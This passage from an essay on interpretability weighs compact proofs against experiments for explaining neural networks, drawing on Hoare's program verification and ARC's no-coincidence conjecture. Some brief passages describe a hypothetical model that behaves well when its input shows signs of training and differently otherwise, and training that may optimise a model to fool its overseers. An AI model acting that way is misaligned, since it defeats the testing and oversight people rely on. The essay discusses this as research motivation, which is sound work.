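Although the explanation was easy to check once the researchers had it, they could not have found it by deduction. The program needs a list that assigns each unit a matrix type and a pair of corners. Without that list, it could only run every pair or return 0%. To find the structure, the researchers fitted matrices to the weights, guessed a relation between them by analogy with modular addition, grouped similar vectors with a clustering program and noticed that the shuffles made the groups trade places.

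A high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound is only weak evidence against it, because the proof may be at fault. Wu and colleagues accept that some of the worst-case assumptions in their proof based on the coset explanation may have been stricter than necessary. They wrote that proof while proposing a rival explanation, and supporters of the coset explanation might have found a better proof.

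### Proof length as a measure of understanding

Gross and colleagues regard a short proof with a tight bound as a sign of understanding. Both properties are needed, because the shortest proof guarantees only 0% accuracy, and running every input gives the exact accuracy without explaining it. Surprise accounting likewise does not count checking every case as an explanation. But the measure partly reflects the skill of whoever writes the proof, since the adjustment described earlier doubled the bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. A short proof can also be unreadable. Nobody will read through 2 million operations, but a person can understand the explanation and the argument that the program never overstates the accuracy.

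In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use a list of virtues from the philosophy of science to compare compact proofs with sparse autoencoders, circuits and the grouping of similar inputs. They consider compact proofs promising because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. They also rate compact proofs well on being hard to vary, meaning that nobody can easily adjust an explanation to fit results that contradict it. A researcher can enlarge a sparse autoencoder to fit its data better, but every addition to a compact proof makes it longer. They rate compact proofs poorly on unification, the ability to connect different observations. Jaburi helped write the group-operation proofs, so the assessment is not independent, but the two do acknowledge that nobody knows how to get useful bounds for much larger networks.

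The most serious objection to the method is that its successes all involve networks small enough for a computer to try every input. For the shuffle networks this takes about two seconds, so nobody needs a compact proof to know their accuracy, and the proofs are useful only as tests of an explanation. In a large language model, trying every input is impossible and a compact proof would be valuable, but such a model also has many more layers in which errors can accumulate.

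Another obstacle is that each network and task needs a new proof written by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build one automatically, at least in principle, from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes several layers with a single list of features. This would be a safer use of a learned tool than most, since a bad crosscoder could weaken the guarantee but not make it false. The proof bounds the crosscoder's error one layer at a time, multiplying the previous bound by the most that the layer can magnify a difference and then adding any new error. If each of four layers could triple a difference, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 0.81, even without new errors.

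Much of the new error arises because several features affect the same ReLU unit at once, while the proof assumes that only the strongest one matters. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature supplied only 30% of a unit's total input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty for such overlaps raised this to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy. With a suitable penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each unit in the middle layer preserved 63% of the full feature set's performance, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The method gives useful bounds for single layers of ReLU units, but the errors for the whole model are still too large for the proof to guarantee anything.

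*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to prove something narrower, that a finding about attention on one input also holds for all inputs within a set distance of it.

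## Arguments on whether experiment can match deduction

The proofs about shuffle networks needed both experiments, which revealed the structure, and a derivation, which confirmed it. Whether either method could be enough alone is disputed. Two of the main arguments favour deduction, one favours experiment, and one casts doubt on both.

### Everything follows from the weights

One argument makes experiments look unnecessary:

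1. A trained network is a program, and all of a program's properties follow from its text.
2. People can work out what follows.
3. What people want to know about a network is a property of the network.

The classic source for the claim about a program's text is Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969), where he writes that all the consequences of running a program "can, in principle, be found out from the text of the program itself".

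His example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It starts with r = x and q = 0. As long as r is at least y, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. For 17 divided by 5, r goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while q rises to 3, so the quotient is 3 and the remainder is 2.

The proof that the program always divides x by y correctly rests on the equation x = r + yq. The equation is true at the start, when r is x and q is 0. Each round subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q, so the equation stays true. The program stops only when r is smaller than y, and q must then be the quotient and r the remainder. The proof covers every pair of whole numbers for which the program stops. If y is 0, the program never stops, and Hoare notes that his method proves only what will be true if a program finishes.

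The conclusion also depends on the machine. On a computer whose largest number is 3, the sum 2 + 3 might give no result, stay at 3 or wrap around to 1, and a proof that involves such sums has to specify which. Hoare thought that once people had proved the program, the compiler and the hardware design correct, only the reliability of the electronics would limit their confidence. A network's text likewise has to include the rounding rules, and no proof about the network can rule out a faulty chip. But a faulty chip can spoil an experiment too, so this is not a reason to prefer experiments.

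The claim that people can work out what follows is much weaker. The equation x = r + yq appears nowhere in the division program, so someone has to supply it. That is easy for a programmer who wrote the program with the equation in mind, but nobody wrote a trained network that way. This seems to me the main reason deduction has stalled on networks as small as the 432-parameter one in AlgZoo. For the shuffle networks, researchers found the missing facts by fitting, guessing and clustering, so experiments supplied what a programmer would already know about ordinary software.

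A defender of deduction can reply that proof tools keep getting better. In *Retrospective*, Hoare (2009) gives what he describes as a crude estimate that faster computers and better algorithms had improved automated proof a trillion-fold in forty years. A trillion is about 2⁴⁰, so if each extra ReLU unit doubled the number of cases, all that progress would let the tools handle about 40 more units. Verifiers often avoid this worst case, but faster tools can't be relied on to replace the missing facts.

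Longer proofs can also be tedious and hard to repair. Hoare calls his twelve-line formal proof of the division program "excessively tedious". Granville (2023), in *Accepted proofs*, discusses flawed proofs that mathematicians could repair because the plan behind them was robust. A machine-made list of a million cases has no such plan, so one wrong case puts the whole result in doubt until someone fixes it. A separate program can check the list, which spares people the tedium but doesn't help them understand why the result is true.

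For most networks in use, people want to know about more than the network itself. Hoare's proof compares the division program with an exact definition of division. There is no such definition of a photograph of a cat, and Hoare later stressed that verification can't protect against mistakes in the specification. A network's accuracy also depends on which inputs it will get, and these have no formal description. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by one of its researchers, concedes that nobody can deduce how often people ask a chatbot about homework and how often about relationships, so these frequencies have to be measured.

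His answer is to learn about the inputs from samples and derive everything else. Suppose a network outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, and its inputs follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is actually 0. The true average output is 0.00135. Running the network on 1,000 sampled inputs gives an estimate that is typically off by 0.0012, nearly as much as the true average. If a researcher instead uses the same inputs to estimate the mean, then calculates the average output from the Gaussian formula, the typical error is 0.00014.

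That gain depends on the inputs being Gaussian. Photographs and conversations follow no known formula, and according to the same account, the organisation has spent very little time on this problem. So even the most committed deductive programme needs observation to describe its inputs.

Hoare came to think that his "basic mistake" had been to set up proof in opposition to testing, which had worked far better than he expected. He attributed this to testing's effect on programmers, since those who keep failing tests leave the profession and the rest learn to concentrate. This explanation gives no reason to expect testing to work as well for neural networks, because programmers don't write their weights. Training removes behaviour that fails on the training examples, but it doesn't teach anyone the habits that make untested code reliable.

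### No number of experiments is enough

The argument against experiment starts from the fact that a researcher can run only finitely many inputs. To say anything about the others, she has to assume that the network treats them similarly, which nothing in training guarantees. A derivation needs no such assumption, so experiments can never match its scope.

In a well-known case from number theory, a very long run of confirming examples misled people. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, for any n above 1, the whole numbers from 1 to n with an even number of prime factors never outnumber those with an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, and 1 has none, which counts as even. From 1 to 10, for example, there are five numbers of each kind. The conjecture is true for every n up to 906,150,256 and false for 906,150,257.

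There is also a specific reason to doubt that networks are uniform. Wu describes a hypothetical model that behaves well when its input contains signs of training, such as the dates of newspaper headlines, and differently when it does not. The model would pass every test that contained the same signs. A single rule that those tests never trigger would be enough to make it behave this way.

Experimenters can reply that they generalize from a network's internal mechanism as well as its outputs. Someone who has seen a clock's gears can predict where its hands will be next week. Similarly, the trigonometric identity in the modulo-113 network gives the right answer for every sum. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that the values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations there, so matching the outputs alone is not enough.

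This reply is good but incomplete. The match holds over some set of data, and a mechanism explains an untested input only if that mechanism is still the one at work. When researchers disabled the attention heads that usually copy the name in GPT-2 small, other heads took over. More experiments of the same kind can't show that nothing similar happens on any other input, because that requires a claim about all inputs. A compact proof can establish such a claim, but its scope then comes from a derivation.

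The researcher at the Alignment Research Center counts an estimate as deductive only if it never assumes that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. If a unit in layer 6 and a unit in layer 8 are correlated on 100 samples, this rule forbids concluding that they are correlated in general, even when the samples come from a calculated description of layer 4 instead of real inputs. By this standard, nearly every finding about a circuit in a language model is inductive at some step.

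Proofs need no assumption of this kind, but the estimates that researchers use when proofs are infeasible do. The same account gives an example in which each number up to 2³⁰ has the value 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average value. A deductive estimator that has checked 1,000 of the values adds them up and counts the rest as zero, much as it left the unchecked outputs of the 20-bit circuit at ½. This requires assuming that the values average zero and are unrelated to one another.

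Mathematicians have proved that the average tends to zero, but nobody has proved that the values are unrelated, and according to the account, an estimator of this sort could perform terribly. So both methods rely on an unproved belief about unexamined cases, either that they resemble the examined ones (sampling) or that they aren't related in a way that would skew the estimate (the presumption of independence).

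Statistics supports the first belief when the samples are random, although this support is of little use for very rare events. Nothing comparable supports the second. The argument therefore works against offering experiments in place of a proof, but it doesn't show that a deductive estimate deserves more trust than an experiment.

### Understanding organisms without deriving them

Biologists understand a great deal about hearts and kidneys that nobody has derived from the laws of physics. If networks resemble organisms in the relevant ways, experiments should produce the same kind of understanding of them.

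Ayonrinde and Jaburi want researchers to approach networks as naturalists, because knowing every part of a network has so far not led to understanding the whole. They add that scientists don't know in general whether particle physics implies the laws of thermodynamics, yet people understand steam engines. They also warn that findings about small parts of a network may never explain its overall behaviour, just as particle physics might never answer a question in social science.

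Biologists have real understanding without derivations. Physiologists know what a heart does, why it has valves and what would happen if one leaked. But they can't put a limit on how much a new drug will affect a particular patient, which is why medicine relies on trials. Of the five tests, biology does well on reason, what-if answers and graspability, and poorly on error bounds. The comparison gives reason to expect the same kind of understanding of networks, but not good error bounds.

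There are more serious objections to the claim that networks resemble organisms. A doctor who has studied a few hearts knows roughly what to expect in others, because people inherit the same body plan. But networks trained from different seeds can use different sets of attention heads, or even different algorithms, for the same task. Developers also replace their models every few months, so there may not be time to study any one of them thoroughly. If very different networks turn out to share many mechanisms, as Simon and colleagues hope, the first objection will be much weaker.

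The Alignment Research Center researcher's defence of sampling for inputs contains another objection. He is willing to learn about the world from samples because nothing has optimised the world to mislead people. Training, however, optimises a model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them. Some animals evolved to deceive predators, but none evolved to deceive physiologists, so methods that work on animals may fail on a network.

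An experimenter can answer that training usually acts on a network's outputs, not on what a researcher reads from its activations, so the readings should be more trustworthy than the outputs. This holds only as long as nobody trains the network on the readings. ARC wants to train models against its own estimates, so it needs estimators that stay accurate under that training. A method that is adequate for observing networks could still be useless for this purpose.

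Experiments can at least make vocabulary borrowed from biology precise. Neuroscientists say that a cell represents an animal's position, and interpretability researchers talk about activations in the same way. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. First, the activations have to carry information about a property. Second, the network has to use that information in its task, so a layer that merely passes it along would not qualify. Third, it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property, so that swapping in other values makes the network treat the input as something it isn't. The Othello network seems to meet all three, since probes could read the board from its activations, and its moves matched the altered board when researchers changed those activations.

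But they reject the idea that a naturalist could observe without prior assumptions. Anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are directions and that only a few are active at once. The TopK design adds the assumption that a feature is rarely important when it is weakly active. Biologists make similar assumptions, but there has been more time to find out whether theirs are wrong.

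Even a complete account of one network, deduced from its weights, may not explain the product that people use, because a chatbot may combine the network with a search tool, a program that selects among several answers, or other networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare systems of many interacting models to a flock of birds, whose movements are hard to explain by studying one bird.

### Whether a short explanation exists

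The last argument counts against both experiment and deduction. To understand a network, a person needs an explanation much shorter than the network. Trained networks may have no such explanation. If so, experimenters have no short explanation to find, and any derivation will be too long to follow.

Shortness alone doesn't make a description a good explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi link understanding to compression but point out that a zip file is shorter than the original without being any easier to understand. AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, with no training data, so, as the Alignment Research Center researcher observes, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed describe the finished network completely. That description would fit on a few pages, but it doesn't explain how the network picks a move, because getting from the description to the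 weights takes the whole training run. He suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster at producing the network.

An explanation can also be short because it leaves out unimportant details. A random string of a million digits has no shorter exact description, but we can describe everything important about it by calling it random. Mathematicians measure this with sophistication, which is roughly the length of the shortest description of a set of which the string is a typical member. A network full of accidental detail could be very hard to compress and still have low sophistication.

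These points make the requirement more reasonable, but they don't show that trained networks meet it. There are two conjectures that trained networks do meet it, in different senses.

### Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable kind of intelligence, and in the weak version they can understand most of it.

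They worry about "alien concepts", which affect a network's behaviour but which people could not understand with any amount of help. A network may use many concepts that people don't have, but people might learn most of them with effort, good teaching and some memory aids. If networks depend heavily on alien concepts, interpretability will fail however good its experiments are.

The hope is that understanding is universal in the way that computation is. Any general-purpose computer can run any other's programs, given enough time and memory. Perhaps any mind above some threshold can understand whatever another such mind understands. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that this is true, and leave both the threshold and the proof to future work.

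The principle as it stands is hard to refute, because if researchers fail to understand a network, an optimist can always say that they need more time or a better explanation. ARC's difficulty with 432 parameters is only slight evidence against it, since so few people have tried. The weak version could be tested if someone specified a share of behaviour that an explanation has to account for, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention the share of variance explained. But a high share can mislead, as with the matrix explanation of the shuffle network, which accounted for most of the variation in the network's scores but missed how the units combine.

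Refuting the principle would probably require a theorem. Someone would need to define what a person with unlimited notes and time could understand, then show a trained network whose behaviour depends on something that person could not. Until then, the principle is better seen as a reason to try than as a tested claim about networks.

### The no-coincidence principle

The other conjecture, from mathematics, is that each digit makes up a tenth of the digits of π in the long run. Nobody has proved it, but mathematicians are confident that it is true. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, argues that they are confident because a surprising statement won't be true without a reason, and nobody can see any reason for π to favour a digit.

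Wu's example of a true statement that needs no reason is that the first 100,000 digits of π include more odd digits than even ones. Random digits would do the same about half the time, so there is nothing to explain. By contrast, among the first n primes, those that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 nearly always outnumber those that leave remainder 1, the only other remainder possible for a prime above 2. The primes with remainder 1 outnumber the others for only one value of n up to 10,000. If coin tosses decided the remainders, the chance of so one-sided a result would be about 1%. Mathematicians have an informal explanation for the bias, but the only known proofs assume strong forms of the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

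A network's success can be surprising in the same sense. Suppose a network correctly labels a million photographs, with ten possible labels for each. Random guessing would achieve this with probability 10 to the power −1,000,000, or about 2 to the power −3.3 million. If the weights take up a million bits, there are at most 2 to the power of a million such networks, far too few for one to succeed by luck. So the principle implies that some structure in the network explains its success. If the weights took up 10 million bits, the calculation would not support this conclusion, because the network could memorise every label.

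Gowers restricts his principle to sufficiently natural statements. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* drops this restriction and applies the principle to every mathematical expression. The principle has a good record with primes and digits, but that record may not carry over to trained networks, because the statement that one particular list of a billion weights gives a low loss is very far from natural.

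Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* states the idea as a precise conjecture that people can try to refute. The first attempt concerned circuits that output 1 on every input. This was too easy to satisfy, because a checking program could accept any circuit that gave 1 on some random inputs, without any explanation of why it did. The property is also unsurprising, since many random circuits give the same output for every input.

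The final version uses reversible circuits, which take in 3n bits, return 3n bits, and always give different outputs for different inputs. The surprising property is that no input ending in n zeros has an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of an output that does too. A typical circuit therefore has about a thousand exceptions to the property, and the chance of having none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. For n = 100, a typical circuit has about 10³⁰ exceptions, but only about one in 10³⁰ of the inputs ending in 100 zeros is an exception, so in practice sampling will never find one.

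Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. One that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with the property has a reason that a computer can check. More exactly, there is one fast checking program that reads a circuit and a hint, such that:

- for every circuit with the property, some hint of manageable length (at most a fixed power of the circuit's size) makes the program accept;
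- for 99% of random circuits, no hint does.

The program is allowed to make some mistakes. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no visible pattern. It has only 2ⁿ possible exceptions, each with a chance of 1 in 2ⁿ, so it has the property with a probability of about 37%. The program must accept every circuit that has the property, and no one can identify any other feature that sets this one apart, so the program has to accept such circuits in general and will often be wrong. If the conjecture required 100% instead of 99%, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists reject. NP = coNP would mean, roughly, that whenever a search like this has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none.

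The Alignment Research Center (ARC) says that a refutation of the computational no-coincidence conjecture might make it give up its belief that networks are explainable and change direction. But a refutation would have to rule out every possible checking program. A proof may be impossible too, because there may be no way to rule out a circuit that has the property by chance. A clever program might also satisfy the conjecture without identifying any structure, in which case ARC would change the conjecture. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* claims that, with a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version implies much stronger ones. If that is right, a critic could attack the stronger versions instead, though refuting one might only show that the extra assumption is false.

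Even if every surprising fact has a reason, people may be unable to find it. Wu thinks it is far too optimistic to hope that every reason is easy to find. He doubts this even for the networks that people can actually produce, because programmers can probably scramble a circuit so thoroughly that no fast program could extract anything from its text beyond its input-output behavior. He hopes only that a program that watches training might find an explanation of the structure the network relies on. If some part of the network never mattered during training, the explanation could treat it as random.

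Even if the no-coincidence principle is true and every network has a reason for its success, people might be unable to follow the reason for any large network. ARC suspects that a hint roughly as long as the circuit would be enough, which is short for a computer but not for a person. If computers could use such hints but people couldn't follow them, that would vindicate ARC's kind of deduction and refute Explanatory Optimism, and the argument from shortness would hold only for people, not for algorithms.

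### Full understanding or useful findings

Experimenters and their critics disagree partly because they have different goals. ARC contrasts its goal of "full, algorithmic understanding" with the partial, human understanding that most interpretability researchers seek. A researcher who seeks partial understanding can accept many of the objections above and continue their work.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how good an explanation has to be depends on what it is for. A developer who wants to nudge a model's behaviour needs less precision than one who has to guarantee its safety. They quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who says there is only "interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision", and add that how to measure precision is also a choice. The circuit that decides who gets the drink, for example, has no single true size in the standard model, because the number of connections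 rose steeply with the share of the behaviour they had to preserve.

The history of program verification gives some support to judging partial findings by their use, because assertions that Hoare designed for complete proofs became useful long before such proofs were practical. Hoare expected in the 1960s that his methods would not reach industry until after he retired, and he was right. When he joined Microsoft in 1999, he found programmers writing assertions such as x = r + yq into their code to catch errors during overnight tests.

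To count as useful, a finding should do better than a simpler method. A probe that detects sentiment in BERT helps someone sort film reviews, but probes on random networks did about as well. Usefulness is also judged by past performance. A monitoring tool that has worked a thousand times may still fail once in a million uses, and the owners of some systems most need to rule out that rare failure.

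Software testing ran into the same limit. Hoare reports that hackers persuaded companies to adopt verification, which accidents had never done because managers responded to each one with more tests. Hackers look for flaws that no reasonable testing would reveal, and he thinks only automatic analysis of the program's text can find those. This is the best argument for the ambitious goal, because a network that people attack, or that behaves differently under test, can also have flaws that testing would not reveal.

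The argument against deduction is that it has produced little so far on trained networks. The Alignment Research Center researcher says that his colleagues don't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure in a network and pass it on to an estimator, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Partial findings from experiments, by contrast, have already explained some mistakes, such as CLIP identifying an apple as whatever is written on a label stuck to it.

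Hoare's view of the division of labour seems sensible. He wants academic researchers to pursue the most general theories and industrial researchers to solve the easiest parts of the most pressing problems, and he leaves engineers to decide when an exact specification would take more effort than it is worth. Engineers would reach that point almost immediately with a network that sorts holiday photographs. They have already taken specification much further for a network that controls an aircraft's collision warnings, which is small enough for their proofs to succeed.
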